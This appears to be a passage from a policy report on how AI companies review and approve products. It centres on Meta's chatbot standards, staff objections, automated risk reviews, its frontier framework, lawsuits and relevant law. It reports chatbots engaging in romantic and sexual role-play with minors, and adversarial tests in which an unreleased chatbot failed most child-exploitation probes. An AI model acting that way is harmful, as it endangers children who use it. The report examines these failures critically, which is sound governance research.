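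Evelyn Douek, who studies technology companies' speech rules at Stanford Law School, pointed out that letting a user post troubling material is different from producing it. Meta had spent years moderating users' posts, and its staff may have carried over a tolerance that made less sense for the company's own product.

### Who approved the rules

According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, approved the standards. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic, so this is fairly strong evidence that they did. The document does not show when they approved the standards, whether they discussed them together, or whether anyone objected to the passages about children.

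The people who approved the rules had much the same mix of skills as the councils at Microsoft and IBM, so a missing specialty does not obviously explain what went wrong. They may not have read the whole document, which was long enough that a lawyer might have studied the pages on defamation and skimmed the rest. But the passages about children carefully distinguished compliments a chatbot could give from those it could not, so they were unlikely to be a drafting mistake.

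Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the examples "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said those policies prohibited content that sexualized children, but that Meta had enforced them inconsistently. If he was right, the approvers had signed off on a document that contradicted the company's own rules, and the people training the chatbots were working from that document.

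Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, shortly before Reuters published its report. It did not revise some others that the reporters had flagged, and it declined to share the new version, so outsiders can't compare the two. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey complained in a letter to Meta that the company had changed nothing until the report made the rules public. Apart from the timing, the complaint is fair, because The Wall Street Journal had reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role-play with users of all ages, and the passages were still in the standards four months later.

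Meta then made larger changes. It blocked its chatbots from having romantic conversations with teenagers or discussing self-harm with them, The Decoder reported. In October it announced controls that would let parents turn off one-on-one chats with AI characters (Ortutay, 2025, *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions*). In January 2026 it suspended all teenagers' access to the characters until it had built a new version.

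### What safety staff said in 2024

Some Meta staff had objected to romantic chatbots long before Reuters saw the standards. Their messages became public in January 2026 because New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had obtained them for a child safety lawsuit. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes the filing.

In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that a product that created underage romantic companions for adults was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block it. According to a message that February, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, also thought adults should not be able to use such characters for romance, and that the chatbots should not have sexually explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers.

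On other points he wanted looser rules. A summary of a February 20 meeting recorded his view that Meta should be "less restrictive than proposed" and should present its approach in terms of choice and "non-censorship". In March one employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" to let parents turn the chatbots off, but that the generative AI group's leaders had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.

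If that is accurate, the refusal of parental controls was an override that Zuckerberg had the authority to make. The evidence is secondhand, because the filing contains nothing Zuckerberg wrote and the employee was repeating what other managers had said he decided. Murati checked Altman's claim about legal clearance for GPT-4 Turbo and found it unsupported, but nobody is known to have checked the managers' account of Zuckerberg's decision. Stone accused the state of "cherry-picking" documents and said that even these showed Zuckerberg asking for limits.

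Nick Clegg, who led global policy until early 2025, also thought the approach unwise. He worried that teenagers might use the companions mainly for sexual conversation and asked, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for". Public policy staff were still among those who approved the standards. They may have disagreed with him, or approved the document after losing the argument.

These messages concern who could use the chatbots and for what. They do not show who wrote or approved the passages about romantic talk with children. The February meeting could have led to looser standards, but no published message connects the two.

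### A chatbot that Meta held back

The same lawsuit produced the best evidence that Meta's testers could stop a launch. Damon McCoy, a computer scientist at New York University, testified about an internal report from June 6, 2025, on an unreleased Meta chatbot product. According to Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026), the product failed 66.8% of the tests on child sexual exploitation and 54.8% of those on suicide and self-harm. Meta said that after seeing the results, it did not launch the product.

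The testers were trying to provoke bad answers, so the failure rates are a poor guide to ordinary conversations. The decision not to launch is more informative. But McCoy also told the court that Meta had released its chatbot features without proper testing (Hughes, 2026, *Meta 'shipped' products without proper testing, expert says in New Mexico trial*). Both could be true if Meta tested some products much better than others.

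Tests also depend on the rules they apply. The standards still permitted romantic talk with children in June 2025, so a tester who followed them would presumably have passed such a reply.

### Software takes over most risk reviews

Meta also has a general risk review for new features. For years, teams of reviewers considered whether a change could violate users' privacy, harm minors, or help misleading or toxic content spread. A 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission requires Meta to review product updates for privacy.

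People did almost all of this work until 2025. That May, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* reported, based on internal documents, that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of the assessments. Under the new system, a product team fills out a questionnaire and receives an "instant decision", as TipRanks summarized it. The decision lists the risks the software has identified and what the team must do before launch.

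Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and that people would still handle "novel and complex issues". That is hard to reconcile with the documents, which describe a plan for software to approve most of the critical updates to Meta's algorithms and most new safety features. The plan also covered sensitive subjects such as AI safety and risks to young people. Products in the European Union would keep a separate review process, according to The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection*.

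There is a good case for some automation. A person who checks hundreds of minor changes will get bored and miss things, and a product team that waits weeks for an obvious answer will look for ways around the review. One person told NPR that a company that wants both speed and quality needs more AI, "because humans can only do so much in a period of time", but she added that the systems need human checks. A former Meta executive thought the change would create higher risks, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*.

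The questionnaire is the weak point because the people who fill it out want to launch, and their answers presumably determine whether a case counts as novel or complex. A human reviewer might notice that a team has described a companion for lonely teenagers as a minor update to a chat feature. Software that checks only the form is less likely to catch this, although Meta could build it to compare the form with the product's code or with earlier cases.

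The chatbot standards complicate this argument because people approved them, so human review evidently doesn't guarantee good judgment. But automation would make such a mistake more harmful. An employee who is told that flirting with an eight-year-old is acceptable might doubt the rule and ask someone about it, whereas software would probably apply it every time. The more decisions Meta leaves to software, the more it relies on the judgment of the few people who write and approve the software's rules.

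Meta has not published the share of reviews it now automates or how often people reverse the software's decisions.

### Who approves frontier models

Meta has separate rules for its most capable models. In the first version, from 2025, Meta promised only that a centralized review would involve "senior decision-makers". The current version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, gives decision-making power to the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk.

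Staff first compare a planned model with similar ones to predict what it will be able to do. They then test it, usually before adding safeguards, for its potential to contribute to a catastrophe through hacking, chemical or biological weapons, or a loss of human control over AI. The two executives use the results to place the model in one of three risk categories: moderate or lower, high, or critical. A high-risk model can launch only if safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level. Meta can continue developing a critical-risk model only if it keeps the risk acceptable.

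After the safeguards are in place, staff assess the remaining risk. The research or product teams review this assessment, along with a group of reviewers from several disciplines "as needed". Then one of the two executives can approve the launch, ask for more tests or demand better safeguards.

The framework is inconsistent about who has the final say. The process description allows either executive to approve a launch, but the accountability section requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The difference may not matter much in practice, because the director works under the Chief AI Officer. A director who wanted to block a model would have to persuade a boss who also controls the team's budget and computing power.

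That boss is Alexandr Wang. Zuckerberg appointed him in June 2025 when moving Meta's AI work into a new organization, Meta Superintelligence Labs (Fortune, 2025). *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) reports that Wang still held the job in July 2026, when Meta released Muse Spark 1.1. The executive who has to make Meta's models competitive therefore also decides whether they are safe enough to release. It is at least clear who is responsible, which it was not for the chatbot standards.

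Employees will be able to report violations of the framework confidentially or anonymously, and Meta promises to protect them from retaliation. But all reports will eventually reach the Chief AI Officer, the director and the company's internal governance staff, so Wang would see a complaint that he had approved a dangerous model. The board of directors oversees compliance but has no vote on a launch.

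Meta published the framework on April 8, 2026, together with a safety report on the first Muse Spark (Meta, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Meta said it had evaluated the model under the new framework before release. Because the framework and the results came out on the same day, outsiders cannot tell whether Meta finalized the thresholds before it knew the model's results.

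None of this would have caught the chatbot rules, because the framework covers only harms that are devastating, impossible without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or irreversible. Meta leaves other harms to its ordinary processes, including the mandatory risk review for launches, which is presumably the one it planned to automate. Meta also promises to publish a "model spec", a description of how its frontier models should behave. This would expose some of its rules to public criticism, though probably not rules as detailed as the ones that caused the trouble in 2025.

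### The courts and the settlement

New Mexico's case against Meta went to a jury in February 2026, and a judge heard a second phase in May, according to the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). In March the jurors found that Meta knew it was damaging children's mental health and that it had hidden evidence of the sexual exploitation of children on Facebook and Instagram, and they ordered it to pay $375 million. On August 6 Judge Bryan Biedscheid added $567 million and ordered new safety measures, including restrictions on chatbots, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). The measures apply only to children in New Mexico, and Meta said it would appeal.

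The verdict was about Facebook and Instagram as a whole, not the approval of the chatbot standards. No known account of the case identifies who wrote the passages about children or explains what the chief ethicist thought of them.

In another trial that August, a former Meta executive who had overseen responsible innovation told a Tennessee jury that Zuckerberg had shut out her views on image filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, which she thought could harm teenagers. She also said that Meta's employees generally meant well on safety, according to Law360's *Zuckerberg Waved Off Filter Criticism, Tenn. Jury Hears*.

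Law360's *'News To Me'* reported that the head of Instagram learned in a California court that the company's lawyers had removed data from a presentation on teen safety before he saw it, to reduce his legal exposure. He testified that it was "all news to me". The testimony concerned social media, but lawyers also helped approve the chatbot standards. Keeping damaging facts from an executive may protect the company in court but leave the executive less able to judge a risk. The Google executives who approved Bard may similarly have seen only an edited assessment.

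Meta settled the California case on August 26, agreeing to pay 52 attorneys general up to $17.1 billion without admitting wrongdoing. Torrez told Fortune (2026) that the settlement was weaker than what New Mexico had won, which included a direct ban on romantic and sexualized chatbot conversations with minors.

*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the settlement will let an independent auditor question Meta's staff and read internal documents and messages. The auditor can report concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general, and Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness. However, the auditor's job is to check compliance with the settlement's terms, and its other recommendations are not binding. The states will apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential.

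## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In most of the ten cases, the people who can overrule the reviewers also have a product to launch or a contract to sign.

| Case | Members | Advises or decides | Who can overrule it | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's sensitive use reviews | Full-time staff and a panel of specialists | Sets conditions on projects | Senior Leadership Team | Case totals and selected cases, but no count of refusals |
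| Microsoft and OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board | Never named | Approval required, according to former OpenAI staff | Unclear | An outline of the procedure |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Unnamed leaders whom the chief executive or a designee appoints | Advises | Chief executive, whose decision the directors can reverse | Its rules and test results, but not its recommendations |
| Google's Advanced Technology Review Council | Rotating senior executives | Decided | Not stated | Selected decisions |
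| Google's review of Bard | Staff reviewers, then senior executives | Reviewers advised and executives decided | The reviewers' manager and the executives | A general defense of the launch |
| Google's reviews of military contracts | Unknown | Unclear | Senior executives | General principles |
| Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council | Leaders of the lab | Advises | Not stated | A short description and one detailed case |
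| IBM's AI Ethics Board | Leaders from every division | Decides | Presumably the Policy Advisory Committee | One refusal with reasons, but no totals |
| Salesforce's Office of Ethical and Humane Use | Full-time staff, with an advisory council that includes outsiders | Advises | Top executives | Rules for customers and a total of product reviews |
| Meta's risk and model reviews | Staff, software and, for frontier models, two executives | The two executives decide on frontier models | The Chief AI Officer outranks the other executive | Its frontier framework, but not its chatbot rules |

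Anthropic, which is not among the ten, relies on a named officer instead of a council. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that its Responsible Scaling Officer approved relevant decisions to train or release models, but that it was unclear whether the officer was meant to make these decisions or challenge them.

Google's executive council and IBM's board could refuse a project, and both drew members from the people who ran the company's businesses. Salesforce's council, which includes outsiders, can only recommend. A chief executive will find it easier to give a veto to colleagues who share the company's aims, but the people who can stop a launch are then often those who would lose the most if it were stopped. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI is a partial exception, because its full-time reviewers can set conditions, although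 the hardest cases go to senior executives.

The written rules for frontier models have a similar weakness. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Ten companies got at least half marks for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model, but seven got 10% or less for giving someone the job of challenging management. For risk governance as a whole, OpenAI scored 35%, Microsoft 25%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%. These scores cover only what the companies wrote down, and the standard is demanding for such a young industry. Still, a company that adopted the best governance practice from each of the 12 would score 75%, so companies could improve a lot by copying competitors.

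Most of the documented refusals come from ethics review. Google and Microsoft turned down uses of face recognition, IBM refused a fever detector, and Salesforce barred some gun sales. Release reviews more often end in approval with conditions, though Meta held back a chatbot after bad test results. Cost is probably one reason, since refusing a customer loses one contract, but by the time a model reaches release review, the company has already spent heavily on it and may have announced a date.

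### Six kinds of failure

The reported failures are of at least six kinds, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Reviewers' independence and power make no difference if nobody consults them. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the joint safety board had evaluated it. Software could prevent this by blocking users' access to a model until someone records the approval. Sales are harder to control this way, because a salesperson can make a sensitive offer in a memo long before there is anything to launch. A company can instead require review for certain customers or uses, as IBM does with a list of uses that always go to its board.

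Review councils need a second source of information in case the first is false. Altman told OpenAI's directors that a safety panel had approved GPT-4 features that it had not approved, and blocking an unapproved launch would not have corrected that statement. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company may withhold or misrepresent what an ethics board needs to know, or hide it in long documents. They advise boards to cross-check several sources and to build good relationships with a few trusted employees. They expect the most objective information to come from internal auditors and outside assurance firms. However, seven of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero for involving internal auditors.

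Accurate information does not help when an executive has heard the reviewers and overruled them, as Mark Zuckerberg reportedly did with staff who wanted parents to be able to turn off Meta's chatbots. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes a workshop at which several groups recommended giving individual employees, oversight committees, investors and directors a veto that nobody could overrule. The participants had come because they cared about responsible AI, and a veto held by so many people would also let one mistaken person stop a useful product. A milder remedy is to make executives explain an override in writing, as Merck does, or disclose it to staff, as Alex Turner proposed at Google DeepMind.

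Giving reviewers more power would not have prevented Meta's chatbot rules, because the reviewers approved them. Legal, policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, signed off on passages that let chatbots flirt with children. They needed criticism from outside the company. Publishing the rules would probably have provided it quickly, since Meta deleted the passages once reporters asked about them.

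When Google removed its ban on weapons, reviewers lost the rule they could most easily cite. Advance notice would have helped, because employees and outsiders could have objected while the change was still a proposal. Stelling and colleagues also recommend publicly recording changes and the reasons for them. They found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat. A record of changes alone would not have saved Google's ban, since the company announced its reasons and went ahead.

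Reviewers can also lose their jobs or their access to developers. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, and Google moved DeepMind's responsibility team into the division that handles lobbying. Schuett and colleagues suggest that board members should be removable only by a special majority and for a special reason such as misconduct, never for their decisions. This would protect a member's seat on the board but not their ordinary job. No company could promise never to transfer or dismiss a safety researcher, so an independent check on its reasons would be more realistic. Such a check would have been useful at OpenAI, where the two sides still disagree about why the researchers were dismissed.

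The right remedy sometimes depends on facts that are still in dispute. Written reasons would have helped with Bard only if the executives knew that two reviewers wanted to block it. If the executives saw only the edited assessment, the reviewers needed a way to reach them directly.

The known failures are probably not a representative sample. An override tends to leave messages and minutes that courts and reporters can obtain, but a team that bypasses review by never filing the form leaves no such record. Bypasses may therefore be more common than the cases suggest.

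### Interviews with ethics staff

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* helps explain why product teams avoid review. It draws on interviews with 25 professionals who do this work, out of more than 150 contacted, and reports that companies rewarded launches and growth in a few headline numbers. A former ethics worker at a large technology company said that sometimes no vice president would defend the ethics team when it got in the way of a launch. Product teams often asked for advice only after they had trained a model, when changes were expensive and the deadline was close.

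Ethics staff also had to quantify harm that had not happened yet. One intern had to find proof that a company would lose more money by leaving its product unchanged than by adding safeguards that reduced use. He never saw strong enough evidence. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganizing its teams. Reorganizations are especially disruptive for people without formal authority, who depend on personal relationships to get work done. Google's responsibility staff went through several larger reorganizations between 2022 and 2026.

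One of the few interviewees who did not work on ethics, a director at a large technology company, gave the opposite view. He said he had never needed his company's fairness team, because a small team could not audit every product and each product team had its own standards. He was right about scale. But he also said that ethical problems rarely surfaced at his company, even though academics had repeatedly criticized its algorithms for racial bias.

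Objecting carried personal risks. One man left his company because he expected that if a serious problem came up near a launch, he would have to blow the whistle without protection. Many people who declined an interview cited nondisclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the study may have missed some of the worst cases as well as some contented employees.

Earlier studies describe less formal arrangements. Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organizations, most of them in the United States, in late 2019. Fourteen worked on responsible AI alone, and 11 did so as volunteers outside their official jobs. Their companies usually acted only under pressure from the press or regulators, so some employees got attention by asking in meetings what would happen if investigative reporters learned of a problem. A few interviewees described stress from the work, and some had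 left their organizations by October 2020.

For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people from established companies with more than 1,000 employees. They identified three beliefs that limited what ethics staff could do: that talented engineers are the best judges of their own products, that technology can solve social problems, and that the market will reward the best solutions. In such a company, a checklist is welcome because it resembles other engineering work, but completing it can give the impression that the ethical work is finished. Metcalf and colleagues compare this with NASA before the Challenger disaster, where engineers and managers followed their risk procedures and gradually came to accept warning signs as normal. Google's decision to accept lower fairness scores carries a similar danger, because a lower standard can easily become the usual one.

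They also noticed that companies rarely talk about products they chose not to launch. Companies learn from one another's public scandals but seldom from a successful decision not to launch, so they tend to miss the same problems. Google's account of its decision on face recognition and IBM's account of the fever detector are useful exceptions.

In more recent research, Deng and colleagues report that the work became more formal after 2023, with a shift toward dedicated jobs, routine fairness tests and oversight boards. Researchers in one study they reviewed interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. In the second interviews, the practitioners thought the industry was taking AI ethics more seriously. Yet in more than 120 of the 161 studies in the review, researchers mention that companies often gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI work. The total includes studies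 from as early as 2019, so it does not rule out improvement, but Deng and colleagues also cite recent examples of this low priority.

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) is based on observations of 11 meetings and four working sessions at one technology organization in 2023, and on interviews with two members of its governance team and three data scientists. The paper warns against generalizing from a single organization. But the attitude in its title ("RAI" stands for responsible AI) would be a problem anywhere, because a developer who thinks the rules are for other people's models has no reason to ask for a review. Microsoft's champs and IBM's focal points are supposed to reach such people, but they may not hear about a project that its developers consider harmless.

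### Designing a stronger council

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an ethics board into five questions, about its responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. Some of these choices seem to matter little in the ten cases. Boards typically have 10 to 20 members. Microsoft's Aether Committee had 20 and IBM's board had about as many, so size can't explain why IBM's board could refuse a deal while Aether only advised.

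Who chooses the members matters more. Schuett and colleagues argue that a board is more independent if it appoints its own members after the first group, because otherwise the company can gradually change the board's direction. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has nearly the opposite arrangement.

They also warn that a board may be unable to act if it needs too large a majority. The effect of a deadlock depends on whether the project can go ahead without a decision. A deadlock in Google Cloud's deal committee could hold up a contract, but if OpenAI's group can't agree, the chief executive can release the model anyway. For a company that wants cautious reviews, the exact majority therefore matters less than whether a launch has to wait for the reviewers' decision.

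A board also needs to be able to call its own meetings. One that meets only on a fixed schedule, or when the company asks, cannot respond to an emergency. A board that met only quarterly could easily have missed OpenAI's week of tests on GPT-4o.

Another proposal is to make the board a trusted contact for whistleblowers that could pass serious cases directly to the company's directors. This might have helped at OpenAI in 2022, when the directors learned of the India test only by chance. But employees would use it only if they trusted the board, and many would hesitate to bring a complaint about the chief executive to people the chief executive had appointed.

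To make a board's decisions legally binding, a company would have to set the board up as a separate organization and sign a contract with it. The contract could include penalties for ignoring a decision, and could still let the company's directors override a decision by the same majority the board reached. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to give up so much control. Meta's Oversight Board was the only board they found with binding powers. Meta funds it through a trust and pays several years in advance, which makes it harder to use funding to influence the board's decisions.

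These proposals are reasonable, but nobody has compared companies that adopted them with similar companies that did not. Schuett and colleagues also point out that a board could make matters worse if other teams relied on it and assessed risks less carefully themselves. This danger is greater for a part-time board that only has time to skim those teams' work.

### The complaint about speed

The main argument against stronger reviews is that they slow a company down while its competitors keep going. One executive told Metcalf and colleagues that a company would be at a disadvantage if it followed rules that "kind of don't even exist". A delay can also harm the public, for example by keeping a useful medical tool from patients or giving a less careful competitor time to win the market.

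Google had many layers of review and fell behind its competitors in 2026, but Cai does not report that anyone named ethics or safety reviews as a cause. Four people told Cai that the company's bureaucracy had made it release models more slowly than "nimbler rivals". Bureaucracy could include such reviews, but two sources pointed instead to a shortage of computing power and to disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders, which left fewer resources for important areas such as coding. The flagship model was reportedly delayed because of weak performance, not an objection from reviewers.

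Google had already tried to speed up its reviews in late 2022 with the "Green Lane". If reviews had been the main obstacle to catching up, this should have made more difference by 2026. The best counterargument is that Gemini 3 briefly overtook its competitors in November 2025, and faster reviews may have contributed. But Google also had outsiders test Gemini 3, which evidently did not prevent it from taking the lead.

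Safety work takes time and money, as OpenAI found when it paused some training and added monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in. But better precautions might have prevented the break-in, so OpenAI was partly making up for having done too little earlier. Some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees similarly argued to their managers that fixing a problem is much cheaper before launch than after. This argument is not always persuasive, because the company benefits from an early launch immediately, while the harm may come later or fall on somebody else.

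Timing also affects how burdensome a review is. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, staff reported better experiences when they joined a project early in its design, because the team could still change direction easily. A company that wants both speed and safety should involve reviewers earlier and drop reviews that serve no purpose. A research leader told Metcalf and colleagues that people won't use a process that is a roadblock and adds no value unless forced to. Slow reviews of trivial changes may encourage product teams to avoid important reviews.

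In several of the ten cases, including OpenAI's hurried tests of GPT-4o, the launch date affected the review more than the other way around. To properly test the complaint that reviews delay launches, companies would have to publish how long they waited for reviewers before each launch, and how long they waited for chips, engineers or better results. None of the six companies is known to do this.

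### What the law requires

California and the European Union now require some AI developers to explain how they govern themselves. California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to write, publish and follow a framework for managing the models' risks. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the framework must cover the company's internal governance, tests, safeguards and cybersecurity. Developers must also publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose whether outside evaluators took part, but they can leave out trade secrets and details that could threaten security. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says the law also sets up a system for reporting critical safety incidents and extends whistleblower protections.

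In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), Commitment 8 of the code requires them to disclose information about their internal governance, and they must also report incidents. The paper accepts that companies may be reluctant to reveal inadequate procedures, but argues that the existing legal duties make this reluctance a weak reason for secrecy. It suggests publishing a general summary and giving sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders.

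Neither set of rules appears to require a review council or to give reviewers a veto. Both focus on the risks of the most capable models, so they have little to do with most ethics reviews. IBM could still build face matching for the Home Office, and Salesforce could still offer its software to ICE. The rules would not require Google to get permission to remove its ban on weapons, because the ban was in its general AI Principles.

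The two laws probably would not have covered Meta's chatbot rules either. A chatbot that flirts with a child can do serious harm, but not the kind of catastrophe that frontier frameworks address. The same is true of Bard's bad advice on scuba diving, so neither law would have stopped Google's executives from accepting the risk.

The California law applies most clearly when a company breaks a rule in its own framework. If Microsoft repeated the India test today with a frontier model, and its published framework required a review first, it might have to pay a penalty. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum at $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for Microsoft, and note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. For example, whether OpenAI broke its own rule on Critical models in its handling of Astra depends on how strictly a regulator reads the rule.

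This kind of penalty may also encourage vague promises, because a statement that a company "may consider" a review is much harder to break than a commitment to a review before every test. Stelling and colleagues found plenty of such vague language in the 2025 frameworks. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) finds that the law, too, aligns only partially or vaguely with ten principles for governing AI, and raises the question of whether disclosure is enough to deal with catastrophic risk. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* is more sympathetic and presents the law as a way to gather evidence for later regulation without freezing a valuable technology.

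Disclosure could have given OpenAI's directors a published rule to check Altman's assurances against, though it would not have directly corrected those assurances, because he made them privately. Whistleblower protection could have been more useful, particularly to the employee who knew about the India test and the two who warned about monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in. Incident reports are also meant to alert regulators to events like the break-in, although a report comes after the damage. Whether the law protects the three dismissed researchers may depend on what they told outsiders, which is the central fact in dispute.

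Someone has to look inside a company to find out whether it follows its own rules. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) considers using outside reviewers and explains why employees might not speak openly to them. Employees may fear breaking a confidentiality agreement, or they may share in the profits from a launch. The company also has a reason to be wary. If a review finds that it knew about a danger and did nothing, that finding could later help prove negligence in court. The paper's suggested remedies include anonymous reports, private interviews and clear guidance on what employees may tell a reviewer.

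Evaluators who work inside the company may learn more. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest this is feasible and valuable, although the pilots were limited and did not cover every important part of the companies' internal use of AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has publicly committed the company to such evaluators. The paper's proposal focuses on how developers use AI in their own research and operations. An evaluator with that job might have noticed that OpenAI's monitoring was not running before the Hugging Face break-in, but would have had no reason to read Salesforce's offer to ICE.
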